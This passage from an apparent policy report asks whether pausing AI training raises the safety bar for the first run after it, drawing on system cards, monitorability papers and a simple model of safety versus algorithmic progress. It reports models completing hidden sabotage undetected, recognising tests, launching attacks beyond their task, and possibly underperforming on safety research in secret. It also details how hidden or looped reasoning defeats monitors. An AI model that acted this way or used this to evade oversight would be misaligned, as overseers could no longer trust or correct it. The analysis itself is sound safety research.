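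OpenAI's Astra similarly behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but needed more safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra in a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra had also reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack capability, so OpenAI encrypted its stored copies of the model, monitored all use of it with tools, and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. Both cases rely on companies' judgements about their own products, not measurements of harm.

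### Evidence from weaker models

Developers usually draw on evidence from earlier models when they assess a new one's safety. As part of its case for Mythos Preview, Anthropic argued that people had used its earlier models very widely without finding signs of consistent, hidden, harmful goals, so a model from much the same process probably had no such goals either. Anthropic gave this continuity argument less weight than before, because the jump in capability from the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was larger than the jumps between earlier releases.

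A halt would weaken continuity arguments in the same way. The jump in capability to the first permitted run grows with the length of the halt, and nobody will have used the intermediate models that developers would otherwise have released. A compute cap would weaken these arguments less, because developers would keep training and releasing models below the limit.

Experiments on weaker models are also less informative about a much more capable one. Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained misaligned models to learn how misalignment arises, and found that small changes to the company's normal training did not readily produce a model with consistent or subtle harmful goals. They used Claude Sonnet 4 models, and Anthropic writes that it is significantly less confident that the result applies to Mythos Preview because that model is so much more capable.

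Nobody can reliably calculate how far such evidence extends. An early version of Anthropic's safety policy called for a sixfold scaling buffer, a margin meant to keep a model from crossing a danger threshold before the next round of tests. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it could not make confident predictions about such a buffer with its techniques and had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. It considered the risk minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly. After a one-year halt, the first run at the old size would be 3 to 10 times ahead, which could exceed that buffer.

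### Weaker overseers

Much safety work relies on people or older models to check a newer one. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that such oversight succeeds less often as the capability gap between the overseer and the model it checks widens. When developers train without interruption, a model only months old can help check its successor. After a long halt, the newest model available as an overseer dates from before the halt. It may have better tools by then, but it has to check a model that benefits from the methods found since.

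OpenAI's monitoring tests give an idea of what an older overseer misses. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the monitor, had to infer what Astra or another copy of Sol had done. When it had only the written reasoning, it usually inferred less about Astra than about Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less. Access to everything the models produced did not close the gap. But when the monitor had only actions and final answers, it did better with Astra than with Sol.

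In another test, OpenAI told the models to carry out a hidden act of sabotage during a normal coding task. Astra evaded detection substantially more often than Sol when monitors read only the models' reasoning. A very sensitive monitor with access to everything caught nearly all of the sabotage, but OpenAI had designed it with little concern for false alarms. Anthropic found a smaller change in a similar test. When Mythos Preview wrote long reasoning, it completed the hidden task undetected in about 3.8% of cases, while earlier models almost never did.

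These tests measure how well models can evade monitoring when researchers ask them to, not how often they would do it unprompted. The results suggest that a wider capability gap matters most when overseers can see the least of what a model does, and that better access to the model's actions can partly compensate for the gap.

### Tests that a model recognises

A good test result is weak evidence if the model behaved well because it detected the test. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such awareness in 41.1% of its Astra samples and 27.7% of its samples from the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Because of this awareness, and because it had only three days for its tests, Apollo concluded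 that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

General capability is probably not the only cause of test awareness. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of tests significantly more often than prior models, although the company had more capable models at the time.

Test awareness doesn't seem to explain all of Astra's improvement. When OpenAI looked only at cases where neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Astra also reasoned less than Sol about grading and monitoring in the coding simulation. But OpenAI can count only what a model writes down, and Astra tends to write less.

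Bad results can be just as hard to interpret. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra carried out attacks outside the intended task in 60 of 499 attempts. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 attempts. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this influenced Astra's actions.

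Test awareness also undermines the 3/n calculation, which is valid only if a model behaves in tests as it does in real use. If a model can tell tests from real use, twelve thousand clean results are weak evidence of how it will behave in real use, and more of the same tests would not help.

### Reasons to expect a level bar

Nobody has an alignment method that works at any capability. Anthropic warns that its findings do not automatically extend even to similar later models, because alignment is so sensitive to the details of fine-tuning. If a method did work at any capability, developers would only have to show that they had applied it correctly, which might be no harder for a very capable model than for a weak one. That would be the strongest case for requiring the same assurance for both.

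Even with a perfect method, developers would have to check how they had applied it. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to keep the model's written reasoning from the software that graded the model, because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to write whatever reasoning scores well. A technical error exposed the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. Anthropic does not know whether this significantly affected the model.

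Evidence from recent models is somewhat encouraging. Mythos Preview and Astra both behaved better than their predecessors, and Sonnet 5 was less aligned than Anthropic's more capable models. If this pattern continues, models will become less likely to attempt harm as the damage they could do grows. For Mythos Preview, however, Anthropic judged that the improvement did not offset the added capability.

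Company safety frameworks give another reason to doubt that the assurance required rises steadily with capability. GovAI's analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the protections required at each. Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before it reached the next level. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in 2025, a model far enough below the next threshold needed only the existing standard, however much better it was than the previous model.

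Suppose, for example, that the thresholds lie one order of magnitude apart in effective compute, and a developer is equally likely to be anywhere between two of them. The first run at the old size would have a 5% to 12% chance of crossing a threshold after a six-week halt, and a 48% to 100% chance after a one-year halt. After a two-year halt, it would cross one or two. Real thresholds concern particular abilities and are not evenly spaced, but the example suggests that a short halt will often leave the formal requirements unchanged, while a long one could add several at once.

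The steps are becoming less distinct in practice. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. A developer close to a threshold therefore needs more evidence than one far below it, even though the formal rule is the same for both.

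Better AI models can also help produce the evidence. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to search for prompts that make its models misbehave, and trains the models to resist them. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in which outsiders hide instructions in the material a model reads, up from an earlier 96.23%.

Anthropic asked an early version of Mythos Preview to review the tasks used in its own reinforcement learning and score how much each might encourage a model to seek power. No task scored above 18 out of 100, except for a few that the model could not evaluate, which staff checked by hand. Reading every task would have taken people far longer. But a misaligned model could have had a reason to give low scores, so the method works best when developers already trust the model doing the review.

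Helper models are a weaker reason to keep the bar level during a full halt than in normal times, because developers can't train stronger ones. A separate question is whether automated research would strengthen assurance quickly enough. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that even if AIs do most of the alignment work, the amount of time they have still matters.

### From "it can't" to "it won't"

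How quickly the bar rises also depends on the kind of safety argument a developer uses. The easiest argument to test is that a model cannot do serious harm. It works well for weak models, because evaluators can watch them fail at the tasks such harm would require. Each gain in capability brings a model closer to doing those tasks, and once it can do them, the argument fails.

Anthropic had largely reached that point by April 2026. It thought Mythos Preview might be able to perform every task in the harmful scenarios Anthropic was considering, given enough computing power, no monitoring and repeated attempts. So it relied on the narrower claim that the model could not do complex harmful work reliably and in secret.

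Developers can combine this kind of argument with monitoring. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes an argument in which developers first show that a model could not cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning in a readable form, and then monitor that reasoning. The written reasoning can leave out part of how the model reached its answer, and hidden reasoning on harmless tasks is acceptable, but the argument fails if the model can do the dangerous work without writing anything down.

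The ability of models to do complex work without written reasoning has become a greater concern within about a year. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) still treated written reasoning as necessary for sophisticated, multi-step work by language models. OpenAI found that Astra can do far more without it than earlier models could. The AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the length of tasks Astra can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

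The alternative is to argue that a model is trustworthy and would not attempt serious harm even if it could succeed. Greater capability does not by itself defeat this argument. OpenAI relies on it for Astra, calling the model's underlying alignment the main way to avoid harm from misalignment. Astra had become harder to monitor, but OpenAI was confident in releasing it because of its better test results. A trustworthy model could still do damage by mistake, which Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview explicitly excludes.

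But test awareness and weaker monitoring make it harder to get evidence that a model is trustworthy. After a halt, a developer that used to rely on a model's inability to do harm might have to show instead that the model is trustworthy, using methods it has tested less. Outside reviewers may not accept that case. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered models no more capable than Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low.

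### A verdict that alignment is solved

If developers resume training once a panel of experts declares alignment solved, the panel's verdict may not hold for the models they train next, unless the panel has found a method that works at any capability. The panel can examine only the methods and models that exist at the time.

Conclusions about how well models can be monitored have already gone out of date quickly. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that its models' reasoning was "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but warned that this might change. One reason for confidence was that models were bad at controlling their reasoning when a user told them what it should look like. In reasoning of moderate length, GPT-5.5 followed such instructions in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, and Astra in 60.9%. OpenAI did not know why the rate had risen, though Astra was also better at working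 without written reasoning. If models like Astra continue this trend, OpenAI expects to have much less confidence in its current monitoring soon.

A company can also lose confidence in its assessment of existing models when it learns more about them. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic later explained that it had become less certain after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The higher rating is therefore poor evidence that greater capability alone calls for stronger assurance, but it shows that an assessment can need revising even if nobody has trained a better model.

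New methods would probably make a verdict out of date during a pause. Suppose a panel decides in January that developers know how to align models with up to three times the effective compute of the last run. By December, efficiency has improved tenfold and developers want to use a new kind of training. The panel may have been right in January, but it never considered the run that developers now propose. A more useful verdict would specify the training methods it covers, the maximum effective compute, and the monitoring tools that must still work.

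Anthropic expects to redo the analysis in its risk update for any new training run that could plausibly change the overall result.

### New methods at the old capability

The equal-capability bar seems to avoid most of these problems. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) described a model that was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as a very low alignment risk. Anthropic could therefore refer to the earlier assessment, though it still tested Opus 5 for new problems. A first permitted run at the old effective compute could reuse older evidence in much the same way.

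That works less well if, during the pause, researchers have changed how models work. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, reported that Astra uses a partly looped design. An ordinary Transformer passes information through its layers once for each piece of text it writes. A looped one repeats some of those layers, so it can do more reasoning without writing anything people can read. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing.

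A halt could make such methods especially attractive. Under a rule that holds developers to the old effective compute, they must use fewer operations as efficiency improves, and a looped design is one way to get the same performance from less computing. But such a design could also weaken the monitoring that regulators relied on when they set the bar.

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that written reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could work out what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. Several critics were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning readable. He expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that do not depend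 on architecture. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. It found that this control increased especially during reinforcement learning, and it is still investigating why.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, directly tested the effect of looping. They used Ouro, a family of small models in which researchers can change the number of loops without retraining. They included the correct answer in each question as the user's guess and told the model to conceal what had influenced it. They then measured how well a monitor could tell from the written reasoning that the model had relied on the guess.

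With eight loops instead of the usual four, the smaller Ouro model's reasoning became less informative. The score for informativeness fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The weights and the model's performance on most tasks stayed about the same, so this comes close to isolating the problem with the equal-capability bar.

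Monitoring scores on the other five tasks changed little, and looped models were not consistently harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. The two Ouro models have only 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, so the results may not apply to a frontier model. These results justify testing a new architecture but are not enough to assume that it is unsafe.

A change in training can also make a model's reasoning less informative, even without a new architecture. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies rewards that fail to capture what developers want as one cause. Other causes are pressure from monitors and accidental grading of the reasoning. A developer might therefore need to check whether its monitoring works even if the architecture and effective compute stay the same.

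Other tools may replace some of the monitoring that is lost when a model's reasoning is unreadable. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compares small models that write out their reasoning with models that reason in internal numerical states, and tests ways to detect when a hint has changed a model's answer. The most consistent tool was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, which worked for both kinds of model. Translating the hidden states back into text also worked for mathematics, but not for general questions. Success depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was readable.

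Outside evaluators without that access would therefore lose the most from a shift to hidden reasoning. The probes also had to be trained on examples from the models themselves. Developers could prepare the procedure during a halt and practise it on small models, but they could not finish building or testing a probe for the first permitted run until that run had produced a model.

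## Whether safety research can catch up with the rising bar

During a halt, safety researchers keep working, but so do the people who make training more efficient, and their progress increases how capable the first permitted run could be. Whether the developer can meet the resumption bar depends on whether safety research or training efficiency improves faster.

### A simple model

The model has three quantities, all in orders of magnitude of effective compute:

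- D is the gap when the halt begins. If D is 1, the next run would have ten times the effective compute of the largest run that existing safety methods can handle.
- b is how much a year of safety research adds to the size of run that safety methods can handle.
- a is how much a year of algorithmic progress adds to the first permitted run.

The gap shrinks by b − a each year, so the pause can end after

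D ÷ (b − a) years

If a is at least as large as b, the gap never closes.

Suppose D is 1 and b is 0.6, so that safety methods can handle about four times as much effective compute each year as the year before. If training efficiency improves 3× a year, a is about 0.48 and the pause lasts about 8 years. A research ban that cut a to 0.05 would shorten the pause to less than two years. If efficiency improves 10× a year, a is 1 and the gap widens for as long as the pause lasts.

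| Safety progress a year (b) | a = 0.05 | a = 0.48 (3× a year) | a = 1 (10× a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 years | 50 years | Never |
| 0.6 | 1.8 years | About 8 years | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.9 years | 1.4 years | 5 years |

When a and b are close, a small error in either greatly changes the calculated length of the pause. In the middle column, lowering b from 0.6 to 0.5 lengthens the pause from 8 years to 50. Nobody knows b to within 0.1, so a regulator can't use the formula to choose an end date in advance.

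The formula assumes that the first permitted run uses the same training compute as the last run before the halt. If developers must instead keep that run at the old capability, algorithmic progress no longer raises the bar, and the wait is D ÷ b, or 1.7 years in the example.

Even if safety research never catches up during a halt, the gap would widen faster without one. Training compute would keep growing about 5× a year, adding another 0.7 to the next run each year. With a at 1 and b at 0.6, the gap would widen by 1.1 a year without a halt and by 0.4 with one.

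A more useful comparison is how prepared people are for the same model with and without a halt. If a is 1, the first run after a one-year halt is ten times ahead of the last run before it. Without the halt, developers would have reached that level in about seven months, so the halt gives safety researchers about five extra months to prepare. A pause can therefore be worthwhile even if it doesn't close the gap, as long as safety research doesn't slow down too much.

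Safety research may also advance through occasional breakthroughs rather than steadily. Suppose each breakthrough adds 2 orders of magnitude and they arrive at random, about three times a decade. The average is still 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. But with a at 0.48, the first breakthrough closes the gap only if it comes within about two years, before the gap grows past 2 orders of magnitude, and the chance of that is about 46%. With a at 1, it has to come within one year, and the chance is 26%. With a at 0.05, researchers have 20 years and the average wait is a little over three, so they will almost certainly succeed. Slower algorithmic progress therefore helps partly by extending the time in which a single breakthrough is enough.

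### The missing measurement

No one has measured b. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, says the same of a related quantity, how much safety research reduces the monthly chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Gan builds an economic model of a company that divides its growing compute among customers, capability research and safety research, and asks what a regulator could promise without knowing how productive the safety research is.

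Gan had to infer from other people's judgements a central value for how much risk safety research removes each month. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives an example in which AI goes from fully automating coding to dominating top human experts in 18 months. In this example, the chance of an AI takeover is 75% at full speed, and strict risk limits reduce it to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. Gan treated the case with strict limits as a 12-month pause and calculated that safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later risk each month, using 5% of the company's compute.

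The model then tests two promises: a cap on the monthly risk, and a limit of 12 months on how late any new capability may arrive. The calculation has four steps:

1. Without any safety research, the monthly risk from the final model is about 57 times the cap. Researchers therefore have to halve the risk about 5.8 times.
2. If the company devotes all its compute to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months. Twenty times the usual compute makes research only 2.74 times as fast, because Gan assumes diminishing returns.
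3. The company therefore needs at least 17.2 months of safety research.
4. It has 30 months in total, the original 18 plus the 12 of permitted delay.

If the productivity of safety research is below 57% of Gan's central value, no rule would let a company keep both promises. At 69% of that value, a company could keep both by spending the first year entirely on safety and then repeating its original development path. All the compute that development didn't need would go to safety, so customers would get nothing until the end of the 30 months. Under this plan, the chance of catastrophe would be about 8%.

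These percentages come from a worked example, not from data. Gan's pauses with safety research also stop dedicated capability research, so the results fit a strict pause better than one in which algorithmic progress continues. The model is more useful for identifying the most important uncertainty, which is how productive safety research would be. If a regulator could rule out very low productivity, it could make a promise that would otherwise be impossible, so experiments that measure productivity would be valuable both before and during a halt.

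### Whether safety research stalls without new models

Belrose argued in 2023 that alignment research would slow greatly in a pause, because researchers need to learn by testing their ideas on real systems. Before GPT-3 in 2020, they had no general-purpose model to study, and spent their time on theory, philosophical debate and small experiments. Belrose thinks a pause would resemble that period.

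Amodei agrees that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant extent. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he disagrees about current models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment.

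If a halt began now, researchers would have much better models to study than they had before 2020. They could examine models that already evade monitors and recognise tests, and deliberately train small misaligned ones. But findings from existing models may not apply to the first permitted run, so Belrose's objection becomes stronger the further that run is ahead of them.

In the simple model, a halt is counterproductive only if it slows safety research enough to outweigh the extra time. If efficiency improves 3× a year and the first run after the halt uses the old amount of compute, a one-year halt produces a jump equal to 41% of a year of normal progress. Without the halt, safety researchers would have had 41% of a year to prepare for the same model, so they are better prepared after the halt if their research keeps more than 41% of its normal pace. If efficiency improves 10× a year, the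 threshold is 59%. Belrose would have to show that a halt slows research to below the threshold, and the period before GPT-3 is weak evidence for that because researchers now have much more to study.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives some support to Belrose's side. Bostrom expects moderate safety progress until developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and then very rapid progress for weeks or months, because researchers can study the actual system. Fast progress might continue for about a year before the easier problems run out. Bostrom therefore often favours developing AGI quickly and then pausing before deploying it.

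A pause at that point has an advantage that Bostrom doesn't discuss. The system already exists, so new training methods don't change what researchers have to make safe. In the simple model, a is zero until developers replace the system. But this helps only if developers can train and study the system without losing control of it or letting someone steal it. Bostrom also assumes the burst of progress rather than drawing it from observation.

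Gan tested how much it matters if safety research works better on stronger models by moving a 12-month safety pause to different points in the 18-month period of rapid progress. If research is equally productive throughout, the pause works best at the very start, where it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Starting then is still best even if research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. Waiting helps noticeably only if half of what researchers learn also goes out of date as models improve. Starting in month 9 is then best, but it only lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 27%.

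A pause only protects people from models that haven't been trained yet, so an earlier pause protects them from more. Stronger models help safety research, but by Gan's numbers that help isn't usually worth the danger of building them first.

### Safety research that speeds up capabilities

The simple model treats a and b as independent, but some safety work also makes models more capable. For example, a better way to get a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capabilities work, and thinks regulators would find it very hard to tell the two apart, partly because companies know much more about the research than regulators do.

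Its forecasts roughly account for safety research also advancing capabilities. They assume a rule under which a company uses 70% of its compute for outside customers, 25% for safety research and 5% for capability research. They also assume that the safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% of the compute would, which doubles the effective compute for capability research.

Suppose a fifth of each year's safety progress also reaches the first permitted run as extra capability. With b at 0.6, that adds 0.12 to a. If a was 0.48, it rises to 0.60, which equals b, and a pause that would have lasted 8 years never ends. If a was 0.05, the wait grows only from 1.8 to 2.3 years. The one-fifth figure comes from an assumption about compute and could be far off when applied to orders of magnitude. Still, the example shows how spillover could determine whether the pause ends when a and b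 are already close.

This example probably overstates the problem if the halt leaves capability research legal. Other researchers would have found some of the same methods anyway, so the estimate of *a* already includes them. Spillover matters more under a research ban, when safety work may be the main legal source of better training methods.

To discourage companies from using safety compute to improve their models, the AI Futures Project proposes making them publish the code and results of the required safety research. Competitors could then use any improvements without doing the research themselves. But publication could also make the work less useful, because a company might keep its best methods out of experiments it has to publish. The group suggests starting with about 5% of compute and raising the share once the rule produces safety progress without too much capability progress.

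### AI labour on safety research

AI agents can also work on safety during a halt. If they double the speed of both safety and capability research, the wait halves when b is larger than a, and the gap widens twice as fast when a is larger than b. The outcome depends on whether AI helps safety research more than capability research.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives reason for optimism about safety work on known problems. In the study, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten such problems, one at a time, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The best methods significantly reduced each problem. They could also outperform ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years of AI safety experience and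 had up to eight hours each to develop an idea.

The methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times the size of the one the agents had worked on. That last result is the closest thing here to a measurement of b, because methods developed during a halt will have to work on a model nobody has trained yet. But it covers only known problems that researchers can score. The human researchers had a single attempt at an idea, so the comparison is also weak evidence of what they could do in a year.

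Scoring is much harder when the question is whether a model is secretly working against its developers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how research by AI agents could then produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety case, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Researchers can't test directly for a hidden intention to deceive, so they have to study stand-ins for it and combine many results into one estimate of the risk. The agents' errors may be harder for people to spot. Agents that share weights and training data may also make the same mistakes, so a hundred studies that agree could provide little more evidence than one. There may also be so much evidence that nobody notices how much of it depends on the same error.

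In this way, AI labour could make b look higher than it is. A regulator would then believe that safety research had passed the bar and let training resume before the gap had fully closed.

AI agents could also do safety research less well than capability research without saying so. Safety researchers sometimes have to create the behaviour they want to prevent, for example by teaching a model to evade monitors, and an agent trained to avoid such behaviour might hold back.

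If an agent openly refused a task, staff would know to do it another way, but a hidden failure could lead them to conclude that a good idea doesn't work. A developer that plans to rely on AI labour during a halt could check for hidden failures by giving its agents matched tasks, described once as safety research and once as capability research, and comparing the results.

Suppose agents were a third less productive on safety work. If all safety research depended on them and slowed by the same proportion, b would fall from 0.6 to 0.4. If a were 0.48, b would then be below a, and a pause that would otherwise last 8 years would never end. The effect would be smaller if people did much of the work or if the agents held back only on some tasks.

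### How long a pause should last

People who disagree about how long a pause should last often also disagree about b, though few give a value for it.

Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, hopes development will take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox summarise the group's proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as roughly a decade of slower and more open development to allow time to solve alignment. Companies would still train new models, but slowly, so safety researchers would have newer systems to study and less overhang would build up than in a complete halt.

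The group doubts that the United States could get that much time by acting alone. It puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because China now learns a lot from their models and methods. An international agreement could provide years or even decades. But it would leave much compute that isn't being used for capability research, which could cause a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed.

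Amodei's year or two is much shorter, and would not require a halt. In the second pacing essay, Amodei writes that it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. On this view, the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and monitor their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The objection matters for the length of a pause because a year or two might close the gap if careful work with known methods is enough, but there is no reason to expect developers to find a new method in that time if they need one.

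Bostrom reaches a similar length by a very different route, asking how to maximise the expected length and quality of life of people alive today. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by ending ageing. Building it immediately then increases their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%:

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

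Waiting makes the launch safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. Bostrom includes both effects and finds that very fast and very slow safety progress each favour an early launch, because a long wait is unnecessary in the first case and achieves little in the second. Moderate progress favours the longest delays. In many cases with a burst of safety progress after AGI, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

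Bostrom's result is weak support for a short pause if one also cares about future generations, whom he deliberately leaves out. In earlier work, he found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if those generations count. The result also depends on superintelligence extending life enormously. If the initial risk is extremely high and safety research achieves almost nothing, never launching is the best choice even in Bostrom's model.

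Bostrom's treatment of uncertainty is useful whatever one's values. In one version of the model, decision-makers don't know how dangerous the system is, and they run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and delay if it keeps failing, which works better than any fixed date. The same reasoning applies to a training halt, because an end date chosen at the start would depend on guesses about D, a and b. However, this approach depends on reliable tests, and a series of passes is weaker evidence of safety if models can recognise when they are being tested.

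Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although they seem to want superintelligence eventually. They expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon. In the simple model's terms, they think D is very large and b is very small.

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett at MIRI) argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that a general call for a pause could lead to an indefinite one, which he considered much worse than a brief pause and probably harmful overall. Grace, writing in November 2026, thinks a permanent stop is unlikely. The rising bar is one specific way an indefinite pause could happen. If the law lets training resume once safety methods are good enough for the next run, and a is larger than b, the pause becomes indefinite without anyone choosing it.

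### When the rising bar should change the plan

The rising bar hardly matters for a short halt. Six weeks of progress at 3× to 10× a year adds 0.06 to 0.12 to the gap, much less than the uncertainty in D. The rising bar also matters less if safety research advances much faster than algorithms. With b at 1.2 and a at 0.48, it lengthens the wait from ten months to 17. It doesn't matter if researchers find a method that works at any level of capability, or if the halt is for a task with a definite end, such as moving models to more secure computers.

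If a is close to b or above it, the rising bar is a reason for a stricter pause. A one-year halt with b at 0.6 and a at 0.48 closes only 0.12 of a gap of 1, so a country that can pause for only a year needs to lower a or make the first run smaller. Restricting research would probably slow safety work too, but it can still be worthwhile. In this example, a ban that cut a to 0.05 would shorten the wait even if it cut safety research by 70%. With b at 1.2, the same ban would lengthen the wait if it cut safety research by more than about 36%. Regulators therefore have a stronger case for a research ban when safety research is slow, and should take more care to protect safety research when it is fast.

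The case for a shorter pause depends on safety research slowing down during the halt. Each extra month helps as long as research stays above the threshold calculated earlier, 41% or 59% of its normal pace. Suppose it starts at its normal pace and then halves in speed every year, as researchers exhaust what they can learn from old models. Extra time then stops helping after about 16 months if *a* is 0.48, about nine months if *a* is 1, and almost four years if *a* is 0.05. A regulator who can't restrict capability research should therefore plan a shorter halt than one who can.

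Several short halts may work better than one long one. If efficiency improves 10× a year, a one-year halt followed by a training run of the old size produces a tenfold jump in effective compute. Four three-month halts, each followed by a run of that size, produce four jumps of about 1.8×. Safety researchers can then study each new model before the next run and check whether their methods still work after a small jump rather than a large one. But each new model could also speed up capability research, so the plan is good only if developers wait until safety researchers have finished studying each model before using it to help develop its successor.

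## Restricting research so that less progress accumulates

The most direct way to keep the resumption bar from rising is to halt capability research along with training, so that developers have few new methods to use in the first permitted run. Scher and colleagues include such a ban in their draft agreement, although they consider restricting research "normally a bad idea". They give three reasons for making an exception:

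- Steady progress would keep reducing the number of chips that inspectors can safely ignore. Under the draft, anyone may keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. If training became 3× as efficient every year, one H100 could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years, and home computers would eventually become dangerous.
- A single discovery could weaken the agreement with little warning. By an estimate they cite, the Transformer alone was worth about two years of ordinary progress.
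- Approaches other than deep learning might need far less computing, so limits on chips would not hold them back.

### What the draft agreement restricts

Besides capability research, Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes the agreement harder to verify, such as work on training one model across many scattered sites. Other sensitive work would be "controlled", meaning researchers could do it under monitoring. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would stay legal, as would the use of existing models.

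An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. The United States and China would be the council's only members at first, partly because a small council can change the rules quickly, which might be necessary if a promising new approach to AI emerged. But this means the two main competitors would decide for everyone else what counts as dangerous research.

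Safety research would stay legal if it neither advanced general capabilities nor endangered verification. Researchers could keep studying existing models and training small ones. They could also train medium-sized models with approval, but inspectors would check that each run used only approved methods, for example from a whitelist. A researcher who invented a training method that made models more honest would have to get it approved before trying it at that size. This would slow safety research, and the delay would depend on how fast officials worked.

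### Checking that research has stopped

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers three kinds of violator. The first is a government with a secret project and perhaps secret data centres. The second is an established AI company, which is highly capable but generally obeys the law. The third is an academic or small group with few resources, who would probably make progress slowly or by finding a new approach, if at all.

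Scher lists 28 measures against them, in four groups. A few of them prevent violations rather than detect them.

| Target | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, search warrants |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, registration of research plans |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, monitoring what people ask AI models to do |
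| Spread of dangerous know-how | 3 | Securing algorithms, data and models that can do AI research |

Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be best at finding secret projects. Scher's model for whistleblowing is a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to informants and their families.

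For declared companies, Scher prefers automated code review. An AI system would read all of a company's code and tell inspectors only about possible violations, so the company could keep its trade secrets. But inspectors would have to confirm that all the code went through the review, that nobody could trick the reviewing system, and that the system was not trying to sabotage the review.

Inspectors could also check large training runs for methods that nobody knew before the ban. A secret group can develop a method on a few chips, but the group may need a large cluster to benefit fully from it, and governments would already be monitoring most large clusters. This check works best against scale-dependent innovations, since those help least on a small secret cluster. It can't detect a method if its inventors wait to use it until training resumes.

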